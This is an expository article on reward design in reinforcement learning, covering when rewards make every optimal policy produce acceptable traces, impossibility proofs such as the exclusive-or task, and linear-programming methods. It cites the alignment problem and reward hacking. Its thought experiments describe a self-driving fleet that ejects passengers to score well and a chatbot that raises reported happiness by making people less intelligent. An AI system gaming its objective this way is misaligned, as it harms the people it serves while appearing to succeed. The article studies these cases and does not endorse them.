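# Designing rewards whose optimal policies produce only acceptable traces

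## The problem: traces, rewards and three meanings of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns to maximize its expected total reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and robots. Reward design means choosing those numbers, and it matters because the agent has no other information about what its designer wants. If a hospital wants its delivery cart to stay out of a crowded waiting room, the cart's expected total reward must be higher for staying out than for going in.

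Designers often find it easier to judge a finished run than to choose the reward's numerical values. Someone who watches a recording of the cart can usually tell immediately whether the trip was acceptable. Suppose the designer has a set of acceptable runs and wants a reward under which an agent that maximises it perfectly will never produce a run outside that set. Whether such a reward exists depends on the environment, on what information the reward may use, and on which of at least three possible meanings of success the designer intends.

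### The decision process

The usual model is the finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state s₀, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, so the state has to contain whatever about the past still matters for the future. A run here ends after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. The record of one run,

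s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, a_(H−1), s_H,

is a trace. Papers also call it a trajectory or a history.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time step, while other policies may depend on the whole run so far. Any policy may randomise. The probability of a trace under a policy is the product of the policy's choice probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities along the trace. The return G(τ) of a trace τ is the sum of its rewards. Some papers discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy is the average of G(τ) over all traces, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Several policies may tie for optimal, and a designer who cannot control how the agent breaks ties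 has to consider all of them.

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A hospital cart starts at the loading dock and takes two steps to reach a ward, so H = 2. In the first step, it goes either around or through the waiting room to the lift lobby. In the second, it drives slowly or fast to the ward. The load always arrives intact if the cart drives slowly, but spills with probability 0.1 if it drives fast. There are four states (dock, lobby, ward with the load intact, ward with the load spilled), and the lobby is the same state whichever way the cart came. The designer accepts a trip if the cart went around the waiting room and spilled nothing.

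| Trace | Designer's verdict |
|---|---|
| dock, around, lobby, slow, ward intact | acceptable |
| dock, around, lobby, fast, ward intact | acceptable |
| dock, around, lobby, fast, ward spilled | unacceptable |
| dock, through, lobby, slow, ward intact | unacceptable |
| dock, through, lobby, fast, ward intact | unacceptable |
| dock, through, lobby, fast, ward spilled | unacceptable |

The designer judges traces, but the agent chooses a policy, and the same policy can produce different traces by chance. For example, the policy "around, then fast" produces an acceptable trace 90% of the time and a spill 10% of the time. Its violation probability, the chance that it produces an unacceptable trace, is therefore 0.1.

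### What a reward may depend on

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows a reward to be a function of the state, r(s), of the state and action, r(s, a), or of the whole transition, r(s, a, s′). All three are Markov rewards because none depends on earlier history. The restriction is made for practical reasons. Standard learning algorithms are designed for Markov rewards, and the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that a reward on whole histories may be infeasible to learn from.

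The choice among these shapes matters. In the cart example, a reward on states alone cannot be used to keep the cart out of the waiting room, because both routes pass through the same states and so collect the same return. The designer can fix this by splitting the lobby into two states, "lobby, came around" and "lobby, came through", though this makes the model larger. Enlarging the state like this is the standard way to make a Markov reward depend on the past.

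Moving from r(s, a) to r(s, a, s′) lets the reward distinguish between traces with the same state-action pairs, but it doesn't change which policies can be made optimal. Replacing a transition reward with its average over the possible next states preserves every policy's expected return, so the optimal policies stay the same. The returns of individual traces can change, however. For example, an intact fast trip and a spilled fast trip contain the same state-action pairs, so the averaged reward gives them the same return.

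A reward may also be stationary, meaning the same at every time step, or time-indexed, meaning it may vary between steps. The distinction makes no difference for the cart, which visits each state at only one time. If the cart could wait in the lobby, a stationary reward would have to be the same for the first minute of waiting as for the fifth, while a time-indexed reward could penalize only the minutes after the first.

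In larger problems nobody assigns a number to each state separately. The designer measures a few state attributes, such as speed or distance to the nearest person, and writes the reward as a function of those. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, give a driving example. Their reward for a self-driving car is a weighted sum

R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c

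of a safety term (−1 if an accident occurs, otherwise 0), a usefulness term (minus the average amount by which the car falls short of the legal speed) and a comfort term (minus the average jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration). It looks sensible. They then imagine a fleet that stops, waits for the confused passengers to climb out, locks its doors and cruises the highway empty at exactly the legal speed. There are no accidents, the ride is smooth and the speed is perfect. Anyone watching would reject the trace at once, but the attributes contain nothing about passengers, and so the reward cannot register the fault. The story is a thought experiment and no fleet has behaved this way; as an illustration of what a short list of attributes can leave out, it does the job.

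### Three demands on a reward

The weakest requirement constrains only optimal policies. An only-good solution is a reward under which every optimal policy produces acceptable traces with probability 1. If just one optimal policy had to be acceptable, a reward of zero everywhere would qualify whenever an acceptable policy exists, because it makes all policies optimal. A policy that randomises between two optimal actions is also optimal, so a single tie can let in an unacceptable trace.

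A designer might also want the returns to sort the traces correctly. A separating solution gives every acceptable trace a higher return than every unacceptable one. For an order-preserving solution, the designer supplies a partial order over traces, which may leave some pairs uncompared, and the returns must match every comparison in it. Separation is the special case in which the order ranks every acceptable trace above every unacceptable one and makes no other comparisons.

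Four rewards for the cart show how these demands come apart. All the numbers below are undiscounted.

- Reward A gives 1 for going around and 3 for driving slowly, and nothing else.
- Reward B gives 5 for going around, 1 for driving slowly, 4 for a fast trip that arrives intact and −5 for a spill.
- Reward C is the same as B except that a spill costs 50.
- Reward D gives 5 for going around, 4 for driving slowly, 1 for a fast trip that arrives intact and −5 for a spill.

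| Trace | Verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| around, slow, intact | acceptable | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| around, fast, intact | acceptable | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| around, fast, spilled | unacceptable | 1 | 0 | −45 | 0 |
| through, slow, intact | unacceptable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| through, fast, intact | unacceptable | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| through, fast, spilled | unacceptable | 0 | −5 | −50 | −5 |

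Under A the single best policy is "around, then slow", with an expected return of 4. It always produces an acceptable trace, so A is an only-good solution. But A does not separate acceptable traces from unacceptable ones, because an unacceptable slow trip through the waiting room earns 3, while an acceptable fast trip around it earns 1. No reward on state-action pairs could separate these traces, because any such reward would give a fast trip the same return whether or not it spills.

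B has the opposite defect. Both acceptable traces earn at least 6 and no unacceptable trace earns more than 4, so B separates the two kinds. But the agent maximises expected return, which is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 for "around, then fast" and only 6 for "around, then slow". The optimal policy therefore drives fast and spills one load in ten. Separation guarantees acceptable behaviour only if the environment is deterministic and at least one acceptable trace is possible, because an optimal policy then produces a trace with the highest return. Raising the penalty for a spill to 50, as in C, lowers the fast policy's expected return to 3.6 and meets both demands.

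Suppose the designer also prefers slow acceptable trips to fast ones, because fast carts annoy the nurses, and prefers both to all other trips. C violates this order because it gives the fast trip 9 and the slow one 6. D matches the order and is also separating and only-good. If the designer had preferred the fast intact trip, B would have matched the full order and still caused the spills. A ranking of traces doesn't specify how much risk of a bad trace is acceptable in exchange for a better one. For this reason, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the deterministic and stochastic cases separately. A reward and a discount factor induce a preference ordering over traces in the deterministic case, and over probability distributions on traces in the stochastic case.

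Abel and colleagues make similar distinctions, mostly in terms of policies. Their set of acceptable policies, or SOAP, is any non-empty collection of deterministic policies that map states to actions. A reward realises a SOAP in the "equal" sense if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return from the start state and every other policy has a strictly lower one. It realises the SOAP in the looser "range" sense if the acceptable policies may differ in expected return but each still beats every unacceptable one. Both conditions constrain every acceptable policy, whereas the only-good demand is satisfied if one acceptable policy scores highest, even if the other acceptable ones score terribly. Abel and colleagues also consider partial orders over policies and over traces of a fixed length, and their condition for a trace order is the order-preserving demand stated above.

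A grid world from a well-known textbook shows why someone might want more than an only-good solution. The grid is four cells by three, with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify that walking into the fire is worse than standing still at the start. This omission is harmless for a perfect maximiser, but for an agent that is still learning or optimises badly, the ranking of suboptimal behaviours is most of what matters.

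### A verifier and two margins

The paper with the driving example contains an earlier formal version of the only-good demand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to define the alignment problem, the gap between the goal a designer writes down and what the designer wants. Their setting is broader than the finite process above because the agent may observe only part of the state, and the reward may be any function of the whole sequence of states and actions. They replace the designer's judgement with an alignment verifier, a function R_a that assigns 1 to a sequence of states if it accords with human interests and 0 otherwise.

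They then add two margins, ε and δ. A probability distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if a sequence drawn from it gets a 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. A reward is an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if every policy whose expected return comes within ε of the maximum yields a δ-aligned distribution. Here ε is how far the agent's expected return may fall short of the maximum, and δ is the probability of violation the designer will tolerate. Setting ε = δ = 0 gives the exact problem, in which every optimal policy must produce an acceptable sequence with probability 1. They think the earlier literature on alignment had been describing this problem in words.

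Reward B for the cart is (0, 0.1)-aligned, since its optimal policy spills one load in ten. Reward A is (0, 0)-aligned, but it leaves little room for error. The policy "through, then slow" earns 3 against the optimal 4, and every trace it produces is unacceptable. An agent that mixes the two policies, going through the waiting room with probability q, loses q in expected return. With a slack of ε, up to 1, the violation probability can therefore reach ε. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would reduce this limit to ε/10 without changing which policies are optimal, so ε must be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward.

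The verifier reads states, not actions. The paper treats this as harmless, presumably because a state can always record the last action. In the cart example, the designer would have to record it, or the verifier could not distinguish going around from going through.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then argue that this definition is too broad. Suppose engineers build robotic cars with a reward that covers safety, usefulness and comfort as well as a good designer could, and the cars perform as intended. Professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. A verifier applied to the whole history of the world would label those sequences 0, and the reward would count as misaligned. The same thing could follow from almost any labour-saving machine. Their other examples include methane from cattle and carbon dioxide from combustion engines. They say that a definition that applies to all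 technology doesn't help identify what is dangerous about AI.

Their remedy is to consider a smaller world, called a buffered environment, which is in effect a simulator. The agent has the same observations and actions as in the real environment but a different set of states, and a mapping takes each real state to a simulated one. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it learns in such an environment and its final policy is δ-aligned there. They class harm that arises later, through parts of the world that the simulator leaves out, as a "butterfly effect" or as malicious use. The requirement is also narrower because it concerns only the policy that the learner outputs, not every near-optimal policy.

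They first use the new definition to prove that learning from a fixed body of data is non-strategic. An image classifier's answers do not influence which images come next, and the verifier checks only the images and their true labels, so its verdict is the same for every policy. If the original data are acceptable, so is everything the classifier does. This argument seems too quick. It needs a verifier that cannot see actions, and that restriction was harmless only as long as states could record them. Once the state includes the classifier's answers, a verifier can reject traces because of them, and the proof no longer works.

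Another drawback of drawing the boundary at the simulator is that the fleet of empty cars would pass as aligned if the simulator for the driving example contained no passengers. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and does so by making them less intelligent. If intelligence is not an explicit part of the simulated state, a human who inspects the sequences may notice nothing.

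The dispute is less pressing than it sounds for a designer who labels the traces of a finite decision process, because such a process is already a buffered environment. The designer decides what goes into a state, and so what the verdicts can be about. Unemployment among drivers, for example, is part of the problem only if the designer includes it. A proof that all optimal policies produce acceptable traces is therefore a proof about the model. The objection does show that "acceptable" has no fixed meaning until the designer settles what a trace contains.

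### The reward hypothesis

All of this assumes that a reward is a suitable way to express what a designer wants. The best-known version of this idea is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. For a long time, people in the field mostly relied on the hypothesis without testing it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

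Testing the hypothesis requires an account of goals that is not already stated in terms of rewards. Abel and colleagues get one from a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first has a task in mind, and then she builds a reward that will get Bob to carry it out. They separate the question of what the task is from the question of what signal can express it to Bob, and they propose that reward answers only the second. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive, and she may think about the task in terms that have nothing to do with numbers. Because the task is defined separately from the reward, one can prove or refute that a given reward expresses it, and they prove that for some tasks no Markov reward can. In the problem of acceptable traces, the task is the designer's set of traces, which the reward must express.

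Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recast the distinction in terms borrowed from linguistics. Rewards are syntax, and their meaning is the preferences over behaviour that they refer to. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two rewards mean the same if they induce the same preferences. The analogy is helpful, but their informal summary overstates the 2021 theorem. They say that every finite process has some SOAP that no Markov reward expresses, whereas the theorem is only that such cases exist. A process with one state and one action is a counterexample to the stronger version, since its only policy is optimal under any reward.

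Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions goals must meet for Sutton's claim to hold. They model a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories. The goal may belong to the agent or, as in the case that matters here, to a designer who watches from outside and may see more than the agent does. A Markov reward that represents the preferences exists exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from classical expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity). The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, constrains how a preference between two futures may change when the same experience precedes both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that this result settles the hypothesis on its own terms.

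This version of the hypothesis is a much stronger claim than a designer of acceptable traces needs. It requires the reward to reproduce every comparison the designer would make, even between two terrible policies. An only-good solution has to ensure that the optimal policies produce only acceptable traces, but it can rank the remaining policies in any order. A designer whose preferences violate one of the five axioms may therefore still find a reward that keeps every optimal run acceptable.

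## Proofs that no suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues use a two-state process to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. The agent visits the states, s₀ and s₁, in turn and can take action a₁ or a₂ in each. Its choice does not affect which state comes next. A run lasts two steps, and the designer accepts it if the two actions differ. This condition is an exclusive-or, because it holds when exactly one of the two actions is a₁.

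Actions a₁ and a₂ have rewards p₁ and p₂ in s₀ and rewards q₁ and q₂ in s₁, and γ is the discount factor.

| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Verdict | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | acceptable | p₁ + γq₂ |
| a₂ | a₁ | acceptable | p₂ + γq₁ |
| a₁ | a₁ | unacceptable | p₁ + γq₁ |
| a₂ | a₂ | unacceptable | p₂ + γq₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to p₁ + p₂ + γ(q₁ + q₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. A separating solution would make each acceptable return larger than each unacceptable one, so the acceptable pair would have the larger sum. The sums are equal, so no separating solution exists.

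The proof works for every discount. A Markov reward scores the two actions in a trace separately and adds the scores, but whether the designer accepts the trace depends on the combination, and every action in an acceptable trace also occurs in an unacceptable one. Letting the reward vary by time step doesn't help, because each state already occurs at only one step. Letting it depend on the next state doesn't help either, because the next state is the same whichever action is taken.

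### The same result for policies

Now let the process run forever with γ between 0 and 1. Let π₁₂ be the policy that takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and define π₁₁, π₂₁ and π₂₂ similarly. The agent returns to s₀ every second step, so the value of π₁₂ from the start is (p₁ + γq₂)/(1 − γ²). The other three values have the same form. If the set of acceptable policies (SOAP) is {π₁₂, π₂₁}, the values of the acceptable policies again have the same sum as those of the unacceptable ones. So no reward realises this SOAP, even in the "range" sense, which only requires each acceptable policy to have a higher value than each unacceptable one.

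If the designer accepts π₁₁ as well, a suitable reward exists in the "range" sense but not in the "equal" sense. A reward of 1 for a₁ in either state puts all three acceptable policies above π₂₂, which earns 0. The "equal" sense also requires the acceptable policies to tie. If π₁₁ ties with π₁₂, then q₁ = q₂, and if π₁₁ ties with π₂₁, then p₁ = p₂. These two equalities make π₂₂ tie with the acceptable policies too, so no reward can exclude it.

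Abel and colleagues also claim that the exclusive-or task stays inexpressible if the designer may choose the transition probabilities or the discount along with the reward. They don't give a detailed derivation, but one follows from the policy improvement theorem, which they use elsewhere in the paper. According to the theorem, if a deterministic policy is not optimal in every state, then changing its action in some single state raises its value in at least one state and lowers it in none. Changing π₁₂ in one state gives π₁₁ or π₂₂, both unacceptable. So π₁₂ can beat them only if it is optimal in every state, and the same goes for π₂₁. But then both actions are optimal in both states, and all four policies tie.

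The same argument covers a more natural task, "always move in the same direction", in a grid with more than one cell where the state is the agent's position. There are four acceptable policies, one for each direction. Any two of them differ in every cell, so changing one of them in a single cell produces an unacceptable policy. All four would therefore have to be optimal everywhere, which would make every action optimal everywhere.

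Their other example of an inexpressible SOAP is less troubling. The agent starts in s₀ and can never reach s₁, and the designer accepts only π₂₁. The policy π₂₂ differs from π₂₁ only in s₁, so the two behave identically and no reward can give them different values. Bowling and colleagues cite an example of this kind as an unsatisfying consequence of defining goals by behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) excludes such cases by definition. A designer who judges traces avoids this problem, because the two policies produce the same traces.

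### The weaker demand

The exclusive-or task does have an only-good solution. One such reward gives the agent 1 for a₁ in s₀, 1 for a₂ in s₁ and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the trace a₁, a₂ earns 2, both unacceptable traces earn 1, and the other acceptable trace, a₂, a₁, earns 0. Every optimal policy therefore takes a₁ and then a₂. An acceptable trace can earn the least because an only-good solution requires only that optimal policies produce no unacceptable traces.

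As in the earlier grid world, a designer may want more than acceptable optimal policies, in case the agent never reaches one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy orderings they can express, not by the optimal policies they can induce, partly because training an agent to find an optimal policy is sometimes infeasible. With the exclusive-or reward, for example, suppose that a learner starts with the acceptable trace a₂, a₁ and changes one action at a time. Either change raises its return from 0 to 1 but makes the trace unacceptable, so if training stops there, the agent is worse by the designer's standard than when it started.

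For an agent that does maximise its expected return, though, the designer needs to know exactly when an only-good solution exists.

### A criterion for only-good solutions

Suppose that the reward may depend on the time step, the state and the action, so that it has the form rₜ(s, a). Then there is a simple answer, which holds for any finite process with a fixed horizon:

**An only-good solution exists exactly when some deterministic Markov policy produces only acceptable traces.**

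Here "only" means with probability 1.

To prove the "only if" part, suppose that a reward is an only-good solution. Backward induction finds an optimal policy for it that is deterministic and Markov. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest reward, whatever happened before. At the step before that, the best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward, and this choice again depends only on the state and the time. Continuing back to the start gives a deterministic Markov policy that does at least as well as any other policy, including those that remember the whole run. Because the reward is an only-good solution, all traces of this optimal policy are acceptable.

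For the "if" part, suppose that a deterministic Markov policy π produces only acceptable traces. Set

rₜ(s, a) = 0 if a is the action that π takes in s at step t, and −1 otherwise.

The return of a trace is then minus the number of deviations from π. No policy can have an expected return above 0, and π has an expected return of 0. Any other optimal policy must also have an expected return of 0, so it deviates with probability 0 and produces the same traces as π with the same probabilities. Those traces are acceptable.

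The cart from the hospital example passes the test, because "around, then slow" never produces an unacceptable trace. The construction's only rewards are −1 for going through the waiting room and −1 for driving fast. The designer would also accept a fast trip that spills nothing, but this makes no difference.

Allowing randomised Markov policies would not make the criterion easier to meet. If such a policy produces only acceptable traces, the designer can pick one action that it might take in each state at each time step. The resulting deterministic policy can produce only traces that the original could produce. Rewards on transitions don't help either, since they cannot make any additional policies optimal.

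The "only if" part depends on the agent maximising expected total reward. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that an agent that weighs the average return against its variance may have to remember the rewards it has already collected, so a search restricted to Markov policies can miss the optimum. The "only if" part also depends on the agent being able to observe the state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that if an agent observes only part of the state and has no memory, its best policy may have to randomise.

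In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use the same penalty for processes that run forever. Their reward is stationary, and so is the policy they want to make optimal, which chooses actions by the state alone. They say that the penalty makes a deterministic policy the only optimal one, which is true except that other optimal policies can differ from it in states it never visits. The penalty also works with a fixed horizon, so a stationary reward is enough if a deterministic policy that ignores the time step produces only acceptable traces.

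The construction tolerates small errors in optimisation. Without discounting, a policy whose expected return is ε below the maximum deviates from π an average of ε times per run. Its probability of deviating at all is therefore at most ε, and so is its violation probability.

However, this construction is nearly useless for writing rewards, because the designer must already know a policy that works, and the reward just restates that policy as a list of penalties. Bowling and colleagues object that goals defined by behaviour leave an agent little to do except carry out the policy that defines the goal, and this reward is an extreme case. The construction settles whether a solution exists, but designers need another method to find a reward that leaves the agent something to work out.

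### Three ways to fail

**Unavoidable chance.** If driving slowly in the cart example also spills the load with probability 0.01, every policy produces an unacceptable trace at least 1% of the time. No reward can then be an only-good solution, even one defined on whole traces, because any optimal policy will sometimes spill. Even an unavoidable spill probability of one in a billion would rule out a solution. The designer has to count some spills as acceptable, change the cart, or relax the criterion to allow a small probability of unacceptable traces.

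**A forgotten coin.** In the next example, some policy does produce only acceptable traces, but it is not Markov. A run has three steps:

1. The agent waits while a fair coin lands, and the next state is "heads" or "tails".
2. The agent waits again, and the process moves to a state m that is the same for both results.
3. In m, the agent says "heads" or "tails".

The trace is acceptable if the agent's answer matches the coin. An agent that remembers the coin can always answer correctly. A Markov policy's answer can depend only on m and the time step, so it is "heads" with some fixed probability p. That answer is correct with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. By the criterion, no reward on states, actions and time steps is an only-good solution.

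Comparing the rewards directly leads to the same conclusion. If saying "heads" in m earns more than saying "tails", every optimal policy always says "heads" and is wrong half the time. If the two earn the same, every policy is optimal, including the one that always gives the wrong answer. The agent's own memory makes no difference, because the reward gives it no reason to use what it remembers.

The reward lacks access to the coin's result. Bowling and colleagues describe a general way to provide it. Given a utility u for each history, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history so far and h·t is that history with the newest transition added. If u is 1 for a run that ends in a match and 0 for every other history, the agent receives 1 on the last step for a correct answer. This reward is no longer Markov, but adding the coin's result to the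 state makes it Markov again.

**One state, no time index.** Suppose a process has a single state, two steps and two actions, a and b, and a trace is acceptable if the agent uses each action once. The Markov policy that takes a and then b is suitable, so a time-indexed reward can solve the problem. For instance, the reward can be 1 for a at the first step and 1 for b at the second.

No stationary reward can make only the acceptable traces optimal here. Such a reward has only two values, r(a) and r(b), and the agent faces the same choice at both steps. If r(a) is larger, the agent takes a twice, and if r(b) is larger, it takes b twice. If they are equal, all four traces tie. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both second-step rewards by the same factor.

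This is the exclusive-or task with its two states merged into one. The original task had a stationary only-good solution because the agent could tell from the state which step it was on. Adding a clock to the state restores that information and turns a time-indexed reward into a stationary one.

### Rewards on states alone

A reward that depends only on states fails on the exclusive-or task because all four traces pass through the same states. Such a reward could not keep the cart out of the waiting room for the same reason. A reward that also depends on the action can differ between the traces.

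State rewards can fail even when the actions have different consequences. Suppose a clerk has one hospital bed and two equally needy patients, Ann and Ben. The clerk can give the bed to Ann, give it to Ben or draw lots with equal chances, and the designer accepts only drawing lots. Let the reward be u if Ann ends up with the bed and v if Ben does, so drawing lots has an expected reward of (u + v)/2. If u and v differ, this is less than the larger of the two, so the best action is to pick a patient directly. If they are equal, all three actions tie, so the two unacceptable actions are also optimal. A reward of 1 for the act of drawing lots solves the problem, because the reward then depends on how the clerk chose the patient.

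This difficulty does not arise if the process is deterministic and different actions always lead to different next states. The sequence of states then determines the actions, so the designer can choose one acceptable trace and give a reward of 1 at each step when the state matches that trace. The reward must depend on the time step. It must also include the final state, because otherwise the final action would not affect the return. In other processes, the designer can get the same control by recording the most recent action in the state.

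### A geometric test for stationary rewards

The penalty construction gives a stationary reward when the chosen policy ignores the time step, but this condition is only sufficient. An exact test uses expected visit counts. For a policy π, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s during a run, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ if there is discounting. The expected return is then

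Σ r(s, a) x(s, a),

summed over all state-action pairs. Skalse and colleagues use this identity throughout their paper. It implies that two policies with the same visit counts have the same expected return under every stationary reward.

The counts represent each policy as a point, with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The points of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. This follows from the case with separate counts for each time step, where the points form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies, as *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows. Summing the counts over the time steps maps this polytope to a simpler one. Every corner of the new polytope still comes from a deterministic Markov policy, but some policies that were at corners may now lie inside it or along an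 edge.

Choosing a stationary reward means choosing a direction in this space. The optimal policies are those whose points lie farthest in that direction. The farthest points may be a single corner, an edge, a larger face or, if the reward gives every policy the same return, the whole polytope. Each corner is the only farthest point for some reward, a standard fact that *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also uses. This gives the test:

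**A stationary only-good solution exists exactly when the polytope has a corner that only policies with acceptable traces can reach.**

If every policy at some corner produces only acceptable traces, the designer can pick a reward for which that corner is the only farthest point. Conversely, if a reward is an only-good solution, at least one of its farthest points is a corner. Every policy at that corner is optimal and therefore produces only acceptable traces.

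In the one-state example, taking a twice gives the undiscounted counts (2, 0), and taking b twice gives (0, 2). Taking each action once gives (1, 1), which is halfway between them. The polytope is a line segment whose corners are both unacceptable, so the test fails. With discounting, the trace a, b gives the point (1, γ), which still lies strictly between (1 + γ, 0) and (0, 1 + γ).

In the exclusive-or task, each policy can be plotted as a point in a square whose axes are how often it takes a₁ in s₀ and how often it takes a₁ in s₁. The two acceptable traces are at opposite corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unacceptable ones are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A line can cut off either acceptable corner alone, which is why an only-good solution exists. No line can separate both acceptable corners from both unacceptable ones, because the square's diagonals cross. Miura generalises this to any finite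 sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies. A reward can put all the acceptable policies above some threshold and all the unacceptable ones below it exactly when the smallest convex shape around the acceptable points does not touch the one around the unacceptable points.

Miura then replaces the single reward with several, each with a minimum that the agent must reach. For the endless exclusive-or process with γ = 0.9, action a₂ earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and the minimums are 2 and −8. The discounted number of uses of a₂ must therefore be between 2 and 8. It is about 4.7 for π₁₂, 5.3 for π₂₁, 0 for π₁₁ and 10 for π₂₂, so the two acceptable policies pass and the other two fail. But this works only if the agent's policy is deterministic. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step has an expected count of 5 and meets both minimums, yet it produces unacceptable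 traces, because it takes the same action in s₀ and the following s₁ half the time.

The test covers every policy that reaches a corner because different traces can have the same counts. Suppose a robot at its base can either polish the floor there, which takes one step, or fetch a parcel, which takes one step out and one step back. A run has three steps, and the designer accepts only runs in which the robot fetches the parcel and then polishes the floor.

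| Trace | Polish | Set out | Come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| polish, polish, polish | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| polish, polish, set out | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| polish, set out, come back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set out, come back, polish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set out, come back, set out | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The point (1, 1, 1) is a corner, but both orders of fetching and polishing reach it, so no undiscounted stationary reward can guarantee that the robot fetches first and then polishes. Discounting separates the two orders because it gives earlier visits more weight. With γ = ½ and rewards of 4 for coming back, 1 for polishing and 0 for setting out, fetching first and then polishing has a return of 2.25, and no other trace has a return above 2. Here the discount partly substitutes for a clock, which it could not do in the one-state example.

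## Computing a reward when one exists

If a process has more than a handful of states, nobody can compare returns by hand to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that do both. Each turns the designer's judgements into a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. Standard software solves linear programs quickly and also detects when the limits contradict each other.

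### From traces to inequalities

The unknowns are the rewards, one number r(s, a) for each state-action pair. Each trace τ is described by its discounted visit counts x_τ(s, a), like those in the geometric test but for a single run. The counts are fixed, so the return G(τ) = Σ r(s, a) x_τ(s, a) is a weighted sum of the unknowns, as a linear program requires.

If the designer ranks τ above τ′, the program includes the constraint

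G(τ) − G(τ′) ≥ ε.

If the designer ranks a pair as equal, the difference has to be 0. Pairs the designer doesn't compare add no constraint. The program maximizes ε while keeping every reward between −1 and 1. An order-preserving solution exists exactly when the largest ε is above 0.

Linear programs cannot use strict inequalities, and a reward of zero everywhere would satisfy non-strict ones, so the margin ε is needed to exclude it. The limits on the rewards keep ε finite, since doubling every reward would double every gap. Abel and colleagues do not include these limits. The inequality in their proof is also reversed, and should be the constraint above. As printed, it requires the difference between two returns to be at most ε, which a reward of zero satisfies for any positive ε.

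A designer who only sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable does not need a separate constraint for every pair. The designer can add one unknown, c, and require each acceptable trace to earn at least c + ε and each unacceptable trace to earn at most c. With a thousand traces of each kind, this takes two thousand constraints instead of a million.

The two-state process from the exclusive-or proof shows the program at work. Actions a₁ and a₂ earn p₁ and p₂ in s₀, and q₁ and q₂ in s₁, without discounting. Suppose first that the designer accepts only the trace a₁, a₂. It has to beat three others:

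- a₁, a₁, which requires q₂ − q₁ ≥ ε
- a₂, a₂, which requires p₁ − p₂ ≥ ε
- a₂, a₁, which requires (p₁ − p₂) + (q₂ − q₁) ≥ ε

Two rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so ε cannot exceed 2. Setting p₁ = q₂ = 1 and p₂ = q₁ = −1 achieves ε = 2. The accepted trace then earns 2, the traces one change away earn 0, and the remaining trace earns −2.

Now suppose the designer also accepts a₂, a₁. Comparing a₁, a₂ with a₁, a₁ still requires q₂ − q₁ ≥ ε, but comparing a₂, a₁ with a₂, a₂ requires q₁ − q₂ ≥ ε. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the largest possible ε is 0 and no separating solution exists.

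### A certificate of failure

The same thing happens whenever the program has no solution. By a standard theorem on linear inequalities, either some reward satisfies all the strict comparisons, or there are non-negative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted differences x_τ − x_τ′ add up to zero in every coordinate. (If the designer also declared some ties, the weights on those may be negative.) Then the weighted left-hand sides of the constraints add up to 0 for every reward, while the weighted right-hand sides add up to a positive multiple of ε. Solvers compute the weights along with the answer, so anyone can check them by adding up the weighted differences, without trusting the software.

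The weights also show which judgements conflict. In the example, the two comparisons with nonzero weight both concern the choice in s₁, where a₂ has to earn more than a₁ after one opening move and less after the other. To keep both judgements, a designer therefore has to include the opening move in the state.

Miura's geometric condition for policies also applies when the goal is only to separate acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. The weights describe a point that lies in the convex hulls of both sets.

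### What the program leaves out

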